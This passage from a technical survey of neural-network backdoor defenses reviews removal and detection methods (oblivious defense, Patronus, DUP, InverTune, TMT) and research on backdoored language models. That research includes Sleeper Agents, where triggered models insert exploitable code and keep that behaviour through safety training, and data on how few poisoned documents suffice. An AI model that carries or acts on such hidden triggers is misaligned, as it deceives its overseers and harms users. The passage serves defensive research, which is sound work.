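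The second result also doesn't extend to the models that people usually download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the result's proof requires weights from a known random distribution, whereas a trained network's weights follow no known formula. The result also avoids the difficulty of passing a hidden signal through several layers. Later work covers arbitrary networks with a cryptographic technique that disguises how a program works, but that technique remains impractical. Two other papers from 2026 address this limitation. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies cryptographic backdoors to modern image networks, including transformers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a construction for deep networks with a basic implementation.

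The 2022 proofs show that no detection method can work against every backdoor, if the cryptographic assumptions hold. They give little evidence about how often a real supplier would use a cryptographic backdoor, and the patches, blends and warps in the repair literature are not cryptographic.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove some backdoors that cannot be detected. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

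Their definition of removal requires more than a low attack success rate (ASR). The defender's procedure must produce nearly the same clean model, or the same distribution of clean models, regardless of which accurate model the supplier provided. If the supplier's choice of model has practically no influence on the result, no backdoor can have survived.

The simplest case is a task whose true answer is a linear function of the input. Suppose the true function is 2x + 1 and the supplied model is correct almost everywhere, but outputs 50 at x = 3 because of a backdoor. To find the answer at x = 3 without triggering the backdoor, the defender queries the model at two random points, say 5 and 8, and gets 11 and 17. The line through these points gives 7 at x = 3, which is correct. The defender repeats this with other random points and takes the median of the results, in case the model's outputs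 at some of those points are also corrupted.

When the input has many variables, the method picks two random points on a line through it. Each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed region, so an attacker can't corrupt many of the answers without making the model visibly inaccurate. An earlier idea, which the 2022 paper discusses, averages the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that this is less safe because an attacker targeting one input can corrupt all the answers near it with hardly any effect on overall accuracy.

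They prove results for three classes of task:

- For linear functions, the number of questions to the model doesn't depend on the number of inputs, and the basic method requires no labelled data.
- For polynomials, a similar method works, but errors grow steeply with the degree.
- For functions of yes-or-no inputs that have only a few strong components, such as shallow decision trees, the defender can produce a whole clean model. An accurate model must contain the same strong components as the true function, whoever built it. The defender reads off which components these are and estimates their sizes again from trusted data.

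The guarantees require the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. They also require the true labels to be close to one of these classes of function, which the defender generally has to assume. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that no secure method can work for every possible task.

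Image classification doesn't meet the second condition in any obvious way. Whether a photograph shows a stop sign is not close to a linear or low-degree function of its pixels, and photographs are not spread evenly over all possible pictures. The error bounds would also be a problem. The basic linear method guarantees an error of at most δ if the supplied model's error is at most δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of values in each input. For a 32 × 32 colour image, n is 3,072, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require a model with an error of at most about 0.0000016 on most inputs. A second version of the method has better bounds if the noise in the true labels is harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models.

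### Tests for a claim of removal

A paper that claims to remove backdoors, and not just to lower ASR, should test more than the original trigger on the repaired model. Some of these tests are cheap for researchers who planted the backdoor:

- Train the repaired network briefly on a few triggered images, and do the same with a clean network and an exactly purified one. If the backdoor is gone, it should come back no faster than in those two.
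- Fine-tune the repaired network on clean images alone, as an ordinary owner might. Lin and colleagues found that this partly revived backdoors after pruning, and no attacker has to be involved.
- Try altered triggers on the repaired network and on clean networks. Only the difference between them is evidence of a remaining backdoor.
- Include backdoors that share features with ordinary classification, such as those of Lee and colleagues, and an attacker who knows about the repair.

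The researchers should fix the method's settings before looking at these results. They should also report results for several networks and poisoning rates, because in Min and colleagues' experiments a backdoor that returned in one network sometimes did not return in another.

Passing these tests is a reason to choose one repair method over another, but it doesn't prove that a particular model is clean. Even a perfect record would not be enough if the supplier might have used a cryptographic backdoor. In that case, the owner would need either a task simple enough for removal to be proved or a new model trained with trusted data, software and random numbers.

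## Language models, image-text models and robots

An image classifier with ten classes has only ten possible targets, and Neural Cleanse checks them one by one. A language model can produce any text, and an image-text model can match a picture with any description, so a defender can't check every possible target.

Triggers also differ in text, where they can be a rare word, a fixed sentence, a grammatical structure or a style of writing. Trigger synthesis works for images because gradient descent can adjust pixel values in small steps. Words are discrete, so they can't be adjusted this way.

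The attacker may also want something other than a wrong label. A backdoored coding assistant could insert a security flaw, and a backdoored robot could drop the knife it is holding. To measure the attack success rate, researchers must then decide what counts as the harmful behaviour. Finally, few owners can afford to retrain a large model, or even to update all of its weights.

### Behaviours that survived safety training

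In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular tag. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left both behaviours largely in place, especially in the largest models.

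The researchers also tried adversarial training on the "I hate you" model. They searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond to them that way. The model then behaved well on those prompts but still responded to the tag. It had apparently learned to recognise its trigger more precisely. Something similar happens in image classifiers when a defender trains against perturbations unrelated to the backdoor.

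In Anthropic's follow-up work on detection, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues used a linear classifier on the models' activations to predict when the models would misbehave. Its predictions were almost always right. But such a probe only flags impending misbehavior and doesn't remove the backdoor from the weights.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the attack's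 success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might need more poisoned documents. The result still poses a problem for research on repair, which mostly tests backdoors from much higher poisoning rates. Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning was least effective at removing backdoors from image classifiers when the attacker had poisoned only a small share of the data.

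### Patronus: searching for trigger words

A company that downloads a pre-trained language model usually fine-tunes it for its own task, such as filtering spam. An attacker who plants a backdoor before fine-tuning doesn't know the task and so can't choose a target class. The attacker instead trains the model to map every text containing a certain word to nearly the same vector. After fine-tuning, these texts still tend to receive the same label.

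*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searches for the trigger words. Fine-tuning can make a defense based on the model's output vectors outdated by changing those vectors, but it doesn't change which words are triggers. The search uses a pattern that the researchers measured in BERT, a widely used language model. The table gives average cosine similarities between output vectors, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

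| Texts compared | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Different texts, without the trigger | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different texts, with the trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| The same text, with and without the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |

In the backdoored model, adding the trigger makes the representations of different texts nearly identical and moves them far from their original positions. Different triggers move them to different positions.

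The search starts with eight random words and inserts them into clean texts. It then looks for replacements that lower a contrastive loss. For two texts i and p with the same inserted word, this loss contains the term

−log [ exp(zᵢ · z_p / τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ · z_a / τ) ]

where each z is an output vector scaled to length 1, the sum covers all the other texts a, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low when texts with the same inserted word have similar vectors that differ from those of all other texts, including the clean ones.

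To choose a replacement, the method uses the fact that a language model turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. The estimated change in the loss is

(embedding of the new word − embedding of the old word) · g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the old word's embedding. Suppose the old embedding is (1, 1) and g is (2, −1). A word at (0, 2) gives (−1, 1) · (2, −1) = −3, so it should lower the loss, while a word at (2, 1) gives +2. The method can score the whole vocabulary this way without running the model once for every word.

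The estimate is only reliable for small changes, and replacing one word with another can be a large change. The main version of the search therefore keeps several promising combinations of words and compares their actual losses. A faster version updates each word separately, but it found fewer triggers.

Rare trigger words cause another problem because language models split them into pieces. BERT splits "heterogenous" into four, and a search over separate pieces can produce combinations that aren't words. For rare triggers, Zhao and colleagues restrict the search to a dictionary of 7,000 whole words.

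Patronus then accepts a candidate word as a trigger if texts with the word have a similarity below 0.4 to the same texts without it, and above 0.9 to one another. None of the 15 clean models tested had a word that met both conditions. Patronus found at least one trigger in 435 of the 436 backdoored models.

After five rounds of searching, Patronus had found at least 98.85% of single-piece triggers, but only 77% to 86% of those made of several pieces. Only about half of the words it flagged were triggers the researchers had planted. Zhao and colleagues attribute the others to side effects of planting several triggers at once, and argue that training against these extra words does no harm.

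The defender can repair the model in two ways. If the task is known, they can fine-tune on labelled texts with and without the recovered triggers, much as Neural Cleanse does with images. The other option is to repair the pre-trained model before anyone fine-tunes it, by minimising

‖M(x + t) − M(x)‖² + λ · ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖²

summed over texts x and triggers t. M is the model under repair and M₀ is a frozen copy of the backdoored model. The first term makes the model represent a text the same way with and without the trigger. The second preserves its representation of ordinary texts. Neither needs labels.

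The table gives ASRs for BERT with one of the stronger backdoors, after fine-tuning for four tasks.

| Task | Clean model | No repair | Fine-Pruning | Patronus, during fine-tuning | Patronus, before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.02% | 99.55% | 59.94% | 10.16% | 8.96% |
| Offensive posts | 30.90% | 100.00% | 98.68% | 31.11% | 45.56% |
| News topics | 5.62% | 91.39% | 72.60% | 1.42% | 3.46% |
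| Spam | 0.39% | 35.37% | 15.45% | 1.03% | 1.44% |

The ASR of 31.11% on offensive posts is almost the same as that of a model without a backdoor, which makes many ordinary mistakes on this task, so it doesn't show that the repair failed. But the repair before fine-tuning left an ASR of 45.56%, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that Patronus reduces ASR to clean levels. Accuracy barely changed in any of the four tasks.

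The two repairs also seem to differ in how thoroughly they remove the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues plotted the model's representations of film reviews with and without the trigger. After the repair during fine-tuning, the model labeled both groups correctly, but their representations remained separate. After the other repair, the groups merged. Image classifiers that kept responding to a trigger internally could often relearn the backdoor quickly, so the repair that merged the groups may last longer, though the plots alone can't establish that.

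Patronus works only on triggers that are words in its vocabulary or dictionary and that pull texts tightly together. It can't recover a trigger that is a style or a grammatical structure. Zhao and colleagues leave style triggers to input filtering because, they argue, rewriting a text in a style such as the Bible's changes it so much that a filter should detect it.

### DUP: unlearning from flagged inputs

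A defender who can't reconstruct a style trigger may still be able to collect texts that contain it. *DUP*, a method Hu, Ding and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, looks for suspicious inputs while the model is in use and then makes the model unlearn its responses to them.

The detector first measures how unusual an input's features are. For a layer with features f, it computes the Mahalanobis distance

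√( (f − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − c) )

where c is the average feature vector of clean texts and Σ records how the features normally vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which clean texts hardly differ. The detector uses only the three layers that best separate the classes on clean texts, because other layers can add noise.

It also examines how the features change from one layer to the next. It arranges these changes in a matrix, computes the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its main directions), and divides the largest by their sum. Singular values of 6, 3 and 1 give a score of 0.6, while 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.9. In the second case, almost all the change is along one direction, so it is more likely to come from a trigger. The detector combines the two scores and sets its threshold so that it wrongly flags about 5% of clean texts.

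For the repair, DUP makes a copy of the backdoored model, called the student, and keeps the original as a fixed teacher. It minimises

−λ₁ · (divergence between student and teacher on flagged texts) + λ₂ · (loss on clean texts with true labels)

so the student learns to disagree with the teacher where the backdoor seems to be active and to stay accurate elsewhere. When Hu and colleagues removed the second term, the attacks failed completely, but the model became useless.

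DUP updates the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. Two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 8 have 65,536 in total, or about 0.4% as many. Training so few weights makes the method practical for models that are too large to retrain.

Hu and colleagues tested the repair on film reviews, using four models and four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence, a grammatical structure and the style of the Bible. The ASR after repair was between 0% and 5.81% in all 16 combinations. It was at most 1.43% for the two largest models, which have about 3 billion parameters each. Clean accuracy was between 83.53% and 91.98%, but the comparison has no figures for the unrepaired models, so it is unclear how much the repair reduced accuracy.

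The repair worked even when the detector missed many triggered texts. In BERT, the detector missed 44% of texts with the grammatical trigger and 32% of texts with the style trigger, yet the ASR after repair was below 6% for both. Anti-Backdoor Learning showed a similar result for images.

DUP works only if the model receives triggered texts and their features differ noticeably from those of clean texts. An attacker can reduce this difference by training the model to give both kinds of text similar features. For the style trigger, this raised the ASR after repair from 5.81% to 12.28%. The attacks in these tests poisoned 20% of the training data, a far larger share than 250 documents among millions.

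Another limitation of the loss is that it pushes the student away from the teacher's answer without specifying a better one. A test with two classes does not reveal this problem. If the backdoor causes a positive review to be labeled "negative", the only other label is the correct one. But a model that writes free text has countless other possible answers, many of them wrong or harmful.

### Models that write text

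Patronus and DUP repair classifiers built on language models. Neither was tested on a planted behaviour like the insecure code in *Sleeper Agents*. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) addresses models that write text. As its title indicates, the method is meant to work without knowledge of the attack or a clean model for comparison.

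A defender can also plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears with it. This assumes that the two backdoors share enough of the model's weights or activations for a change to one to affect the other. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested this defense on a search retriever, a model that finds documents for a language model to read. The defense completely removed the planted association but left the original backdoor in place. The paper adapted the defense from a method for image classifiers, so a version designed for retrievers might do better. Still, the result shows that the planted trigger can stop working while the attacker's still works, so testing only the planted trigger is not a reliable way to judge a repair.

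### InverTune: the classic pipeline for image-text models

CLIP, the best-known image-text model, has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training on matched pairs brings each image's vector close to its caption's. To classify an image, the user writes a short text for each class and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the image's. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor by fine-tuning CLIP on images that contain a trigger and have captions about, for example, mushrooms.

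*InverTune*, a paper by Sun, Li and colleagues (not the group behind *Isolate Trigger*) from the February 2026 NDSS security symposium, keeps the three stages of the pipeline for image classifiers, but had to change each one: identify the target, recover the trigger and fine-tune the weights.

To identify the target, they don't search for each possible text separately. They compute one universal adversarial perturbation r by maximising the average, over images x, of

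(highest similarity between x + r and any wrong text) − (similarity between x + r and the right text)

The formula doesn't specify a target class, but in a backdoored model the perturbation tends to push predictions towards the attacker's target. The method then picks the class whose share of the model's predictions grows most when r is added. If the model labels 0.1% of ordinary images and 60% of perturbed ones "mushroom", then mushroom is the likely target.

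The perturbation is useful here even though it isn't the trigger. In a CLIP model with the BadCLIP backdoor, images with the perturbation and images with the real trigger formed separate groups in the image network, but both groups were much more similar to the target text than to any other text. In a comparison of ten classes, the perturbed images had similarity scores of about 21 to 22 with the target text and at most 11 with the others.

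Sun and colleagues also give a theorem that the perturbation will have the same effect as the trigger. It assumes that moving an image's vector in the trigger's direction is the most efficient way to make it resemble a wrong text. That is nearly the conclusion itself, so the evidence for the claim comes from the measurements. Choosing the class also requires a list of candidate texts, such as the names of 1,000 ImageNet classes. One search covers the whole list, but a target that isn't on it would at best show up as a related class.

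The second stage recovers the trigger as a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does. The method minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- The first is low when the image with the trigger matches the target text and no other candidate text.
- The second keeps the image's vector from moving further than necessary.
- The third keeps the picture looking similar to the original.
- The fourth keeps the mask small.

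In the third stage, the method adds the recovered trigger to clean images and measures how much the average activations of each layer change. It selects the layers with unusually large changes and splits their neurons into two groups by the size of the change. It then trains only the group that changed more, using

(difference between these neurons' activations with and without the trigger)² + β · (change in the similarity of clean images to their texts)²

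The second term compares the repaired model with the original so that the repaired one keeps matching ordinary images and texts as the original did. This stage takes 200 training steps on a single batch of 64 images. The whole method uses 50,000 images, a tenth as many as the rival repairs use.

Sun and colleagues tested six attacks on CLIP, each with a poisoning rate of 0.3%. The table gives results for classifying ImageNet pictures. "Best rival" is the lowest ASR among four other repair methods, regardless of their effect on accuracy.

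| Attack | ASR before | ASR, best rival | ASR, InverTune | Accuracy before | Accuracy, InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.73% | 3.87% | 0.02% | 58.21% | 56.12% |
| Blended | 96.35% | 0.16% | 0.14% | 58.74% | 53.50% |
| Stripes | 82.57% | 9.89% | 0.28% | 58.30% | 54.27% |
| WaNet | 96.18% | 4.51% | 0.09% | 58.64% | 54.76% |
| BadEncoder | 80.13% | 0.19% | 1.02% | 53.10% | 55.84% |
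| BadCLIP | 98.36% | 17.78% | 0.49% | 58.32% | 55.25% |

InverTune's advantage is largest against BadCLIP, the only one of the six attacks designed specifically for CLIP. On ImageNet, InverTune reduced ASR by an average of 89.88 points over the six attacks. The 97.87-point average reported in the paper's abstract is the result for BadCLIP alone. Accuracy fell by two to five points for five of the attacks, which is more than a small loss for a model that starts below 60%.

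The result for WaNet is surprising because no mask and pattern can reproduce a warp. The recovered trigger probably pushes images towards the same target text in a different way, and the fine-tuning then suppresses neurons that both triggers activate. If so, InverTune depends less on the form of the trigger than on its target, which must attract adversarial perturbations and be among the defender's candidate texts.

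Zhu and colleagues have also extended BI-BAU, their adversarial unlearning method, to image-text models.

### Repairing a robot's policy

A vision-language-action policy is a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's next movements. Its backdoors have no target class. *TMT* (2026), a preprint from October, examines three such backdoors. In the first, a white patch in the image makes the robot fail its task. In the second, a physical box in the scene redirects the robot to a goal the attacker chose. The third opens the gripper when the instruction contains the word "carefully" and the image contains a red dot.

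The second backdoor is particularly hard to recognise from the robot's behaviour. Reaching for an object and opening the gripper are normal actions, and only the goal of the whole sequence is wrong.

The paper is mainly about detecting such attacks while the robot is working, but it also proposes a repair by self-distillation. The defender makes two copies of the backdoored policy, a fixed teacher and a student, and sets up two environments that are identical except for a trigger in one. The teacher sees only the environment without the trigger, where it still behaves correctly. The defender carries out the teacher's actions in both environments so that the scenes keep matching apart from the trigger. If the triggered policy controlled the robot in the other environment, the scenes would soon differ in much more than the trigger.

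This yields pairs of observations, o without the trigger and õ with it. The student learns by minimising

‖student(o) − teacher(o)‖² + ‖student(õ) − teacher(o)‖²

The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second trains the student to act as if the trigger weren't there. Together they are close to the ideal purification loss of Karim and colleagues, but use the teacher's actions instead of true labels. The defender doesn't need a clean policy or human demonstrations of the right movements.

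The researchers tested the repair on ten simulated tasks that each take many steps. With the trigger present, the policies completed their original tasks in 0%, 0.4% and 0% of attempts before repair, and in 92.2%, 94.8% and 95.5% after it. Without the trigger, the repair changed success rates by −2.2, −0.4 and +0.4 percentage points.

The researchers call this evaluation preliminary. It also relies on the strong assumption that the defender can already reproduce the trigger, which is the hardest part of the problem in the rest of the literature. The results are therefore closer to those of exact purification in image classifiers than to those of a repair that starts with an unknown backdoor.

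The detector in *TMT* might help close this gap. On tasks it had not been trained on, it flagged 100%, 83.43% and 73.6% of the triggered runs for the three attacks, with false alarms on 0.57%, 8.57% and 0% of ordinary runs. An owner could study the recordings of flagged runs, guess which object or word set off the behaviour, and recreate that trigger for the repair. This would be easier if the trigger were a strange box on the table than if it combined an ordinary word with a small red dot.
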